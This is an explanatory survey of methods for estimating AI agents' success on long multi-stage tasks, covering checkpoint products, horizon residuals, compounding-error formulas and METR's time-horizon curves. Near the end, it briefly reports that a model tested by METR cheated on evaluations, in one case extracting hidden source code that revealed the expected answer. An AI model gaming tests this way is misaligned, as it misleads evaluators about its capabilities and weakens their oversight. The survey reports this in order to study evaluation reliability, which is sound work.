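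These methods differ from the milestone method mainly in their starting states. Multilevel splitting starts each level from runs the system itself produced. Subset simulation makes small random changes to such states and keeps the results that still pass the level. In both, the starting states are meant to appear about as often as they would in ordinary runs that got that far. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) gives an unbiased estimate for splitting with fixed levels in an idealised setting. That guarantee doesn't cover starting from a human reference solution, which is a single state the agent might never produce. Starting from the agent's own saved runs is much closer to splitting, provided there are enough of them.

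Researchers have begun to apply these techniques to language models, though for rare single outputs rather than chained tasks. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses subset simulation to estimate how often a model gives extreme responses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses a form of multilevel splitting to estimate how often very small models produce a particular token, with probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion. The splitting method often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but a method that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates counted for much more. Underestimating a dangerous capability could leave a model without safeguards it needs, so it matters whether the milestone method tends to overestimate or underestimate.

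### A test against full runs

Højmark and colleagues checked the milestone method on ten short tasks in which each stage depended on the one before. The tasks involved files, Python programs, logic and arithmetic, and had between two and eight stages. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o or, for some tasks, the weaker GPT-3.5. For each task, the researchers did 100 full runs and 100 trials per stage. They told the agents to submit an answer at the end of each stage so that a program could check it.

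The later trials started from the agent's own successful runs, chosen at random, and kept the text of the run so far and the number of messages left. This avoided most of the advantages that a human reference solution can give an agent.

Højmark and colleagues then graded the same full runs under two rules. The strict rule required the agent to submit the right answer at every stage, in order, while the looser rule required only the right final answer. The table shows the results in percent, with the upper end of the 97.5% interval for each checkpoint product in brackets.

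| Task | Stages | Full runs, every stage in order | Checkpoint product | Full runs, final answer only | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 1 | 0.1 (0.3) | 3 | 0.8 |
| Debugging program | 2 | 30 | 36.4 (45.2) | 40 | 5.0 |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 20 | 17.6 (23.2) | 25 | 0.0 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 72 | 66.6 (75.3) | 76 | 13.8 |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 38 | 31.7 (39.8) | 48 | 1.7 |
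| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 46 | 39.2 (47.7) | 79 | 0.4 |
| Food sales | 2 | 73 | 76.9 (84.4) | 95 | 5.5 |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 27 | 24.8 (32.8) | 29 | 1.7 |
| Freon volume | 2 | 58 | 55.6 (64.9) | 91 | 0.2 |
| Double then double | 8 | 96 | 95.2 (96.6) | 96 | 0.4 |

The method worked well under the strict rule. The checkpoint products averaged 44%, close to the 46% average for full-run success rates, and the full-run rate fell inside the interval on nine of the ten tasks.

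The exception was the agent-script task, with a product of 0.1% and a full-run rate of 1%. Only seven of the 100 first-stage trials had passed, and their solutions were poor. When the researchers restarted the second stage from a human-written solution, the product rose to 4.3%. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* attributes the low original estimate to the poor starting states. But using such states is reasonable in itself, because a full run would also have to continue from whatever poor state the agent had produced. The larger problem is that there were only seven of them. The full-run rate is also uncertain, because it comes from a single success, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. This was the only task in the test where success was rare, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the method works on the tasks it was designed for.

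When only the final answer counted, the full-run rate was above the interval on seven tasks. On two of these, marathon pace and Collatz sequence, the difference was less than two percentage points, which could easily be chance with 100 runs. The other five gaps are too large to dismiss. On freon volume, for example, the agent got the right final answer in 91% of full runs, but the checkpoint product was only 56%.

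The method underestimated success because it counts only runs that follow the planned route. On the scavenger hunt, 33 of the 100 full runs reached the right final answer without a correct submission at every stage. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* gives several reasons this can happen. An agent may do stages in a different order or skip an unnecessary one. In one task, an agent that failed a stage still had a one-in-twelve chance of guessing its result. In another, the agent calculated in marathons per hour instead of the expected kilometres per hour. Agents also sometimes completed a stage but forgot to submit the answer or used the wrong format.

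Højmark and colleagues chose tasks that suited the method, so the underestimate could be larger on open-ended work such as debugging a large program, where a person can often fix the errors in any order.

### Why expert best-of-N did worse

Expert best-of-N estimates averaged 3%, compared with 58% for full runs graded on the final answer. The estimates also had little relation to task difficulty. Each task had only three expert-guided runs, but the main problem is the factor of 1/(i(i + 1)).

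Expert best-of-N resembles importance sampling, a statistical method that makes a rare event more common and then reweights the results to correct for this. Here the expert makes success more common, and the factor is supposed to correct for the expert's help. If nearly every step the model suggests would make progress, the expert adds almost nothing and the factor should be close to 1, but the method never uses a factor above 1/2.

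In the "double then double" task, the agent submits the number 1, then doubles it and submits the answer, and so on for eight submissions. It succeeded in 96% of full runs, but the estimate in the table is 0.4%. That matches (1/2)⁸, the estimate if the expert accepts the first suggestion at each of the eight steps. Adding one more trivial step would halve the estimate without making the task noticeably harder. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula could convert the bits of expert help into a reliable success rate.

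*Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* proposes an alternative called the Expert Completion Ratio. An expert judges which of the suggested steps would make progress, uses their share as the success rate for that step, and continues from the best one. On the same ten tasks, these estimates averaged 41%, far closer to the full-run rates, though the estimate for freon volume was only 24%. The method assumes that an agent can never recover from a step the expert rejects, which becomes less realistic as models get better at correcting their mistakes. Judging many suggestions at every step also takes a lot of expert time on long tasks.

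### What a supplied checkpoint gives away

A checkpoint can make a stage easier than it would be in a full run, partly because it reveals how to divide the task. An agent that starts at the storage stage of a migration doesn't have to work out that the schema comes first, and the evaluators usually tell it what to do next. In a research task, choosing the right experiment may be harder than carrying it out, so this help could remove the hardest part.

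The files in a prepared state also show which design the reference solution used, and the agent can rely on that design to work. In a full run, the agent might instead spend hours on an approach that passes the early tests but makes a later stage impossible.

A reference solution also tends to be clean, with no abandoned files, half-finished changes or hidden mistakes that the stage tests missed. The agent-script results suggest that this can matter a lot. The two products imply that the agent passed the second stage in more than half of its trials when it started from the human solution, but in only one or two percent when it started from its own poor solutions.

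The agent usually gets a fresh budget of time and tokens for each stage. In a full run, it might reach the last stage with little budget left and a long record of earlier work to keep track of. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the agent both with equal budgets for each stage and with a total budget that matches the full run.

These advantages tend to push qᵢ above rᵢ, but a checkpoint can also make a stage harder, because the agent may have to understand someone else's code that it would have written itself in a full run. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* reports that human reference solutions biased results in both directions. Direct measurements on software benchmarks show that the difference between qᵢ and rᵢ can be large. To see how much an agent benefits from knowing the plan, Peng and colleagues recommend running some trials in which evaluators name the next stage and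 others in which they give only the final goal.

### Guided subtasks in Cybench

Evaluators can give away parts of a solution without preparing any states, as they did in *Cybench*, an early cybersecurity benchmark (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024). It has 40 tasks from hacking competitions where the goal is to find a secret piece of text called a flag. Agents were tested on each task both unguided, with only the task itself, and guided, where they also answered a series of questions leading up to the flag, such as which file contains a particular weakness.

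Later questions sometimes revealed the answers to earlier ones. In one published example, the second question asked the agent to identify a file, and GPT-4o got it wrong. The third question named that file. GPT-4o answered the remaining questions correctly and found the flag, so it scored four out of five on the questions and received full credit for the guided task. Guided agents could also get more turns. An unguided agent had 15 for the whole task, while a guided agent had 5 per question, or 25 in this example.

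Zhang and colleagues reported the share of questions answered and the share of flags found as separate scores. The table gives the results for four of their eight models, with one attempt per task.

| Model | Flags found, unguided | Flags found, guided | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
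| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

The model o1-preview answered the most questions but found fewer flags than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both modes, so a high average across stages did not mean it finished more tasks. With guidance, the average share of flags found across all eight models rose only from 9.7% to 10.9%. One task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so most of the differences for single models could be chance. Guidance may have helped more on hard tasks. With it, GPT-4o solved a task that had taken the fastest human team 52 minutes, whereas no unguided model solved one that had taken more than 11 minutes.

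These scores are now only of historical interest. Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete every Cybench task, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. Researchers who still use the benchmark can also leave out the guiding questions. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), for example, scores only whether the agent submits the correct flag and averages the results over three runs per task.

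### Later practice at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind still tests hard stages separately, but its more recent cyber results are counts of solved challenges rather than products of stage rates. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) looks for the bottleneck stages in typical attack chains that attackers find hardest. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google describes a benchmark built on this approach and says it has retired its other cyber evaluations because they added little information.

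The benchmark's older challenges test individual bottleneck tasks, while its newer ones simulate attacks with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest older challenges and none of the 13 newer ones. The older challenges are separate exercises rather than successive stages of the newer ones, so multiplying their scores would not predict success on a full attack.

Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if at least one succeeded, so the 11 out of 12 is not an average stage success rate either. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would solve a challenge about 10% of the time with 10 attempts and 87% of the time with 200. The zeros on the newer challenges also depend on the number of attempts. For a single challenge, 200 failures put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 1.5%, compared with 26% for ten failures.

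## How far do checkpoint scores and full runs differ?

A supplied checkpoint can make a stage easier or harder, so evaluators need full runs of the same task to measure the checkpoint product's error. Peng and colleagues proposed a measure for comparing the product with the full-run success rate. Most published experiments don't make the whole comparison, but they show that an agent's own earlier work can sharply reduce its success at later stages.

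### The horizon residual

The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the checkpoint product divided by the observed end-to-end success rate:

horizon residual = ln(checkpoint product / end-to-end success)

It is zero if the two rates agree, positive if the agent does worse in full runs than the checkpoints predict, and negative if it does better.

Peng and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has four repairs to make. It succeeds at each repair 80% of the time from a supplied checkpoint, so the checkpoint product is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the agent also completed 41% of its full runs, the checkpoint scores would fully explain the drop from 80%. Suppose instead that it completes all four repairs in 10% of full runs. The residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, which means the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as the checkpoint scores predict.

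The logarithm makes it possible to split the shortfall between stages. The checkpoint product is q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ and, by the chain rule, end-to-end success is r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ. Dividing the first by the second gives a product of ratios qᵢ/rᵢ, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

horizon residual = ln(q₁/r₁) + ln(q₂/r₂) + … + ln(qₙ/rₙ)

In the example, the four terms might be 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The table shows the full-run success rates these terms imply.

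| Repair | Success from a checkpoint (qᵢ) | Stage term | Success in full runs (rᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.2 | 65% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 3 | 80% | 0.6 | 44% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.1 | 72% |

The third repair has the largest term, so evaluators would probably investigate it first. The split is valid only if every stage is necessary and evaluators can grade the full runs at the same stage boundaries as the checkpoint trials.

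A stage term shows where a shortfall appears, which may not be where it began. For example, the agent's first repair might pass its own tests but break something the third repair depends on. The first term would then be close to zero and the third would be large, even though the mistake was in the first repair.

The residual doesn't identify the cause of a shortfall either. Peng and colleagues describe a software benchmark where the harness shortened the agent's history partway through 71 runs. None of those runs succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. The shortening might have caused the failures, or it might have happened more often in runs that were already going badly. To find out which, evaluators would have to change only how the harness handles history, then measure both the checkpoint product and end-to-end success again.

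### Bugs fixed in sequence

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 sequences of real bugs from 54 Python projects. There were 304 bugs in total, and 97 of the sequences had three each. The fixes within a sequence touch overlapping code, so an early edit can affect a later bug.

Seven models attempted the sequences, each with three ways of managing its history. In one mode, the agent started each bug from a supplied checkpoint, which contained the developers' fixes for the earlier bugs. In another, it worked through the bugs in order on top of its own edits, with a new conversation for each bug. On average, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs from the checkpoints and 36.5% on top of their own edits. The rate was lower on top of their own edits for all 21 combinations of model and history management.

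The results for GPT-5.5, averaged over the three ways of managing history, show where the loss occurs.

| Position of the bug | Fixed from correct earlier code | Fixed after the agent's own edits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| Second | 70.4% | 40.5% |
| Third | 75.9% | 28.2% |

The first bug starts from the same code in both modes, so the two rates should be equal, and they almost are. The later bugs are no harder than the first when the earlier code is correct, so the drop at the second and third positions must come mainly from the agent's own earlier changes to the code.

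Jin and colleagues also looked at individual failures at the second and third positions, using the simplest way of managing history. In 318 of 663 cases (48%), the same model had fixed the same bug when it started from the correct earlier code. This count is weaker evidence than the table, because an agent that fixes a bug on one attempt may fail on the next, even from identical code.

The agents continued after a failure, so the per-bug rate in sequence includes many bugs that they attempted after the sequence had already failed. The conditional stage success, rᵢ, counts only runs that fixed all the earlier bugs. The drop of 22 percentage points per bug therefore doesn't by itself show that the checkpoint product would badly overestimate end-to-end success. GPT-5.5 fixed every bug in about 23% of sequences and fixed the second bug in 40.5%, so its success rate at the third bug after fixing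 the first two must have been at least about one half, far above the 28.2% in the table.

The rates for whole sequences are much closer. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of sequences when each bug started from correct code, and in 17.0% when they built on their own edits. Jin and colleagues did not multiply their stage scores into a prediction, but the 20.0% can roughly stand in for one. If an agent makes one independent attempt at each bug from a checkpoint, its chance of passing them all is the product of the qᵢ for that sequence, so the share of sequences passed estimates the average product. The horizon residual is then ln(20.0/17.0), or only about 0.16.

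Success on whole sequences fell for 17 of the 21 combinations, stayed the same for two and rose for two. Jin and colleagues suggest that a correct earlier fix can leave something useful for the next bug. That may be true, but the increases were only one and two sequences out of 100 and could easily be chance.

GPT-5.5's results also show why it matters to multiply success rates within each task before averaging. Multiplying the table's three average rates for starting from correct code predicts 33% end-to-end success. But the model fixed every bug when starting from correct code in only 24% of sequences, almost the same as its 23% in full runs. The residual is about 0.37 when the rates are averaged first and about 0.04 when they are multiplied within each task first. The sequences are also not a random sample, because Jin and colleagues kept only those where another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could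 fix more than half of the bugs when starting from correct code.

### Milestones in a growing codebase

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap on longer projects. It divided the history of seven software projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes with a single development goal. Agents attempted each milestone either independently, starting from the project's official code at that point, or continuously, building on their own earlier work. Independent scores were about 80% or more, while the best continuous score was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On the scikit-learn project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% independently and 21.1% continuously.

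These figures are Deng and colleagues' averages of milestone scores, not end-to-end success rates. Each milestone's score combines the share of required new tests that the agent passed with the share of its changes to test results that were improvements rather than breakages. Opus 4.6 scored 38.03% but fully completed only 8.46% of milestones. The agent could start the next milestone once it had submitted the previous one, whether or not the work was correct.

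Agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate throughout the continuous projects, but they also kept breaking features that had worked. An error that the agent didn't repair could lower the scores of many later milestones, so part of the gap comes from counting the same mistakes repeatedly. The independent scores are also high partly because annotators revised the task descriptions until strong agents could do most of the milestones in isolation.

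Deng and colleagues did not multiply their milestone scores to predict the result of a whole project. If an agent had a 93.2% chance of passing each of scikit-learn's 12 milestones, it would pass all 12 only 43% of the time. Evaluators would have to compare that 43% with the share of continuous projects in which the agent passed every milestone, not with the 21.1% average. The fall from 93.2% to 21.1% shows that independent and continuous work give very different scores, but it can't be converted into a horizon residual.

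### When full runs do better

The residual can also be negative, as it would be for the tasks where Højmark and colleagues found that the checkpoint product underestimated success. In a full run, an agent may see an error message at a later stage, realise what went wrong earlier and fix it. It can't do this in a checkpoint trial that ends at the first failed stage. An agent may also find a route that avoids a stage it usually fails.

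*Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark of scientific imaging problems, contains a few examples of such recovery. In 22 cases, the agent's plan and its separately tested code were both wrong, yet 3 of these succeeded end to end. In 7 other cases, both were right, but 2 of these failed because the agent did not fit the parts together correctly.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that dependence between stages can raise or lower overall success. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work out sales tax in five steps, explains that overall success is higher than the product of the step success rates if errors cluster on the same hard cases, and lower if passing work between steps creates new errors.

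*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to making the whole comparison, and it found a large negative residual. It tested 19 models on simulated business systems, where an agent sends requests to other programs to complete a job. Each system had up to 20 subtasks, built one after another, and each subtask was designed against the state left by a successful run. For each model and system, the study multiplied the success rates on the single subtasks and compared the product with the success rate on the chains.

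For chains of two subtasks, the predicted and observed rates were both about 84%. For chains of 20, the product predicted 41.4% and the models achieved 74.4%, a residual of −0.59. These figures leave out two of the eleven full-length systems, where no model completed the chain. Including them lowers observed success to 60.9%. But even if the predicted rate for both were 100%, the overall prediction would be only 52%, so the residual would still be negative.

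The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the grader did not require success at every subtask. A chain passed if the last subtask and the earlier results it depended on were right. Many subtasks did not affect the last one, and half of the successful runs on the nine systems needed at most 14 requests for 20 subtasks. The average success rate on a single subtask was 92.9%, so a chain with only four necessary subtasks would succeed 74% of the time (0.929⁴), about the same rate as the chains of 20.

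Wan and colleagues think the gap also reflects consistency within a run, since a model that handles the early part of a system tends to handle the rest. The agent in the earlier example understands the software in half of its runs, so its end-to-end success rate is 50%. If it starts afresh from a checkpoint for each of the two stages, it passes each one half of the time, so the product of its checkpoint scores is only 25%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from this effect and how much from the grading.

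### What has to match

A horizon residual is informative only if the checkpoint trials and the full runs test the same agent under comparable conditions. Both should use the same model, prompt, tools, memory and harness. Each checkpoint's starting state, visible history, revealed goals and budget also matter, as does whether the supplied states are compatible with each other.

The starting state can matter even when almost all of the work in it is correct. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 198 states in which an agent had declared a programming task finished although hidden tests still failed. (Their "residual" means leftover work, not the horizon residual.) They then gave five models the same request from both the original clean state and the flawed one, without mentioning that the earlier attempt had failed. On one source benchmark, success rates were 20.6 to 53.5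 percentage points lower from the flawed states, even though the median flawed state already passed 98.4% of the tests. Most failed runs on that benchmark ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start.

Li, Liu and colleagues selected states that contained errors and came from other agents, so an average full run would probably be affected less. But the result shows what can happen if a stage test misses a small error and the full run continues from the flawed state, while the checkpoint trial starts from a clean one.

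Visible history is a separate condition, because two agents can start with identical files but different histories. Jin and colleagues tested its effect by letting agents keep their conversation from one bug to the next. The average success rate rose only from 36.5% to 36.9%, but GPT-5.5's rose from 42.2% to 46.8%. Peng and colleagues, however, cite a controlled test in which errors in a model's earlier output lowered its later accuracy.

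Starting from a checkpoint can remove the need to remember information from earlier stages. *HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) gave models control of a simulated hospital robot. In one chore, a card that appears only in the first picture shows which of two instruments the surgeon is keeping, and the next subtask is to pick up the other one. Of the six runs that reached this subtask, three failed, two of them because the robot took the wrong instrument. Jena and colleagues plan to test subtasks separately, with such facts stated in the instructions. Those trials would show whether the model can do the physical work, but not whether it can remember what the card showed. So far, they have results from 15 of their 60 planned full runs and none from the separate trials.

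*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joined ordinary computer tasks into 347 chains of two to four tasks, and gave agents either all the tasks at once or one at a time. Three of the four models completed more chains when the tasks came one at a time, though no model completed more than 31% of the chains either way.

The total budget was 75 steps per task in both modes, but the agents could divide it freely only when they saw all the tasks together. Grading also differed. When tasks came one at a time, the evaluators graded each one immediately, so an agent kept its credit even if it later undid the work. The experiment can't separate the effect of revealing the goals from the effects of budget and grading. A comparison between checkpoints and full runs has the same problem if evaluators name the next goal and give the agent a fresh budget at each stage.

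Compatibility is the hardest condition to meet, because the agent's solution can be valid and still not fit the next supplied state or the next test. In one *ChainSWE* sequence, the developers had changed five files to fix a bug, but the bug description named only two, and the agent changed only those. Its edit to the main file was correct, but it failed a test for a later bug because the test relied on the developers' other changes.

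Among the later failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single file, missing edits outnumbered unnecessary ones by about nine to one. Some of the missing edits were real mistakes, but others may have been changes that nobody could have inferred from the description. They believe such changes account for only a small portion of failures. Still, part of the gap they measured probably comes from differences between the agent's fix and the developers' fix rather than from errors.

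### Small samples and the choice of stages

Residuals need a lot of data, especially when success is rare. With mᵢ independent trials at stage i, m₀ independent full runs and an end-to-end success rate of P, the variance of the estimated residual is approximately

(1 − q₁)/(m₁q₁) + … + (1 − qₙ)/(mₙqₙ) + (1 − P)/(m₀P)

In the four-repair example, 100 trials at each repair contribute 0.01 to the variance, and 100 full runs contribute 0.09. The 95% interval for the residual runs from about 0.8 to 2.0, so the agent succeeds about two to eight times less often than the checkpoints predict. With only 20 full runs, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.7, and the shortfall could range from almost nothing to a factor of 15. There is also about a one in eight chance that all 20 runs would fail, which would make the estimated residual infinite. Peng and colleagues therefore want evaluators to decide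 in advance how they will treat zeros, and to publish the raw counts.

If the checkpoint product is close to zero, failure on every full run is very little evidence of whether the product is accurate. For the agent with a 20% chance of passing each of five stages, evaluators would expect no successes in 100 full runs whether the predicted 0.032% was correct or ten times too high.

Grading errors add to the uncertainty. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a judge disagreed with 1.4% of verdicts from tests written by hand for a benchmark, but 32.4% of verdicts from tests inherited from software projects. Errors can also bias the residual. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 5% of correct work. If it grades each of four checkpoint stages but only the final result of a full run, it lowers the checkpoint product by 19% and end-to-end success by 5%. The residual then falls by about 0.15, although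 the agent's work is unchanged.

The choice of stages and checkpoints can change the sign of the residual. Peng and colleagues raise this possibility in principle but report no experiment that demonstrates it. The agent-script task of Højmark and colleagues comes close to doing so. Its checkpoint product is 0.1% with checkpoints from the agent's own solutions and 4.3% with checkpoints from a human solution, while the success rate in full runs is 1%. The residuals are about −2.3 and +1.5. The 1% is too uncertain to show which prediction was better, but an evaluator who used only one set of checkpoints would not have known that the other gave a residual of the opposite sign.

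To guard against this, Peng and colleagues recommend choosing, before seeing any results, several reasonable ways to divide the task and prepare the checkpoints. They would draw a conclusion about the direction of the gap only if the residual has the same sign under all of them, and would otherwise report the range.

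## Can an error rate predict success on longer chains?

A horizon residual requires trials at every stage as well as full runs. A compounding-error model needs much less data, because evaluators measure only a failure rate on short tasks. The model is useful when a chain is too long or expensive to run often, but it works only if the failure rate follows a known pattern as tasks get longer.

### The simplest formula

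In the simplest version, an agent passes every one of n stages with the same probability, p:

end-to-end success = pⁿ

Besides equal and independent stages, the formula assumes that the agent can't recover, so any failure ends the run.

Evaluators can also use the formula to find the length at which success falls to some level s. Setting pⁿ equal to s and taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so

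n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per stage (p) | Stages at which success falls to 80% | Stages at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |

When p is close to 1, −ln(p) almost equals the failure rate, 1 − p. Halving the failure rate therefore roughly doubles the chain length at which the success rate is 50%. A one-point improvement on a test of single stages, from 98% to 99%, raises that length from 34 stages to 69.

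Small errors in p matter just as much. Suppose an agent fails 10 of 1,000 single-stage trials. The estimate of p is 99%, with a 95% interval from about 98.2% to 99.5%. The formula predicts that the agent will complete 37% of 100-stage chains, but the interval for that prediction is 16% to 62%.

Using the average stage success rate as p also biases the prediction upward whenever the stages have different success rates, because the product of unequal rates is smaller than their average raised to the number of stages. This is why the formula gave 25% for the five-stage agent, whose true success rate is 13%.

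### When earlier errors cause later ones

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested whether p stays constant when a model repeats one easy step many times. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model didn't need a plan or any outside knowledge, so its failures must have come from carrying out the steps.

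The researchers tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs with no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, the drop would have taken 69 turns. Larger models also lasted many more turns than smaller ones with nearly the same first-step accuracy, a difference that a single-step test would have missed.

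Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, possibly because the text in front of the model was getting longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone explains some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

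Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. Larger models also showed the effect. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but got worse as the researchers added errors to the history.

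Self-conditioning can't lower end-to-end success if the first error ends the run, because every run still in progress has an error-free history. It matters when an agent can make mistakes and still pass a stage, because a success rate measured from clean starts may then overestimate success on later stages. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning on more realistic agent benchmarks, including one on online shopping.

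Models trained to reason before they answer did much better. The Qwen3 thinking models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewards correct answers rather than likely text, or because the setup deletes their earlier reasoning. Removing old history also helped models that don't reason first, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

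In a final test, Sinha and colleagues measured the most words a model could process in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 processed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the pⁿ formula, these results imply about one error in 9,750 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini. But a model can add numbers in groups and combine the results, so this task is not necessarily a chain. These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer errors of this kind.

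### From steps to human working time

Most real tasks don't divide into equal steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. They recorded more than 800 human attempts and gave each AI agent about eight attempts per task. They then fitted a curve to each agent's results:

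success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, usually the geometric mean time of successful human attempts. The values of h and β are those that best fit the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The larger β is, the more steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon describes task difficulty, and an agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that a thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task. The scores come from full runs and, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes, include the agent's recovery from mistakes. METR's curve therefore doesn't depend on every error being fatal.

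In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours by March 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

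METR published a major update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

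These values also depend on how METR grades the runs. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR said the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating runs.

### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler explanation for the results of Kwa and colleagues. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of the task is the same however far it has got. Minutes here are minutes of human working time. Success then halves with every additional h of task length:

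success = (1/2)^(t/h)

An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 25% of the time at two hours and about 6% at four, because doubling the length squares the success rate. This is the pⁿ formula again, with very short stretches of work as the stages. Here h, one hour in this example, has the same role as a radioactive half-life.

Ord suggests that a constant hazard would arise if longer tasks consist of more subtasks and failing any one fails the whole task. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about 1/69 of it.

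For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues originally estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data. METR's March 2026 estimates, cited in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, are about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. One ratio is below the prediction and the other is above it, so a pair of horizons for one agent is a weak test.

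The human results fit a constant hazard less well. People succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the success rate would be only 0.4% if the hazard were constant (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is the figure for four half-lives). Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting mistakes, or that the graph combined people with different levels of skill.

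### Hazard rates that fall

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard curve for survival times that allows the hazard rate to change:

success = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The scale λ sets how long tasks can get before success drops, and κ sets how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, with the best models between about 0.6 and 0.9. For humans, κ was about 0.37, so their hazard falls faster.

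The table compares three curves for an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The slopes of the Weibull curve and METR's curve were chosen to give an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull (κ = 0.70) | METR's curve (β = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 12 minutes | 87% | 80% | 80% |
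| Success at 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success at 2 hours | 25% | 32% | 36% |
| Success at 4 hours | 6% | 16% | 23% |
| Success at 8 hours | 0.4% | 5% | 14% |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 9 seconds | 17 seconds |

An agent with a falling hazard does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than the constant-hazard model predicts. METR's curve also has a falling hazard whenever β is 1 or less, as it is here.

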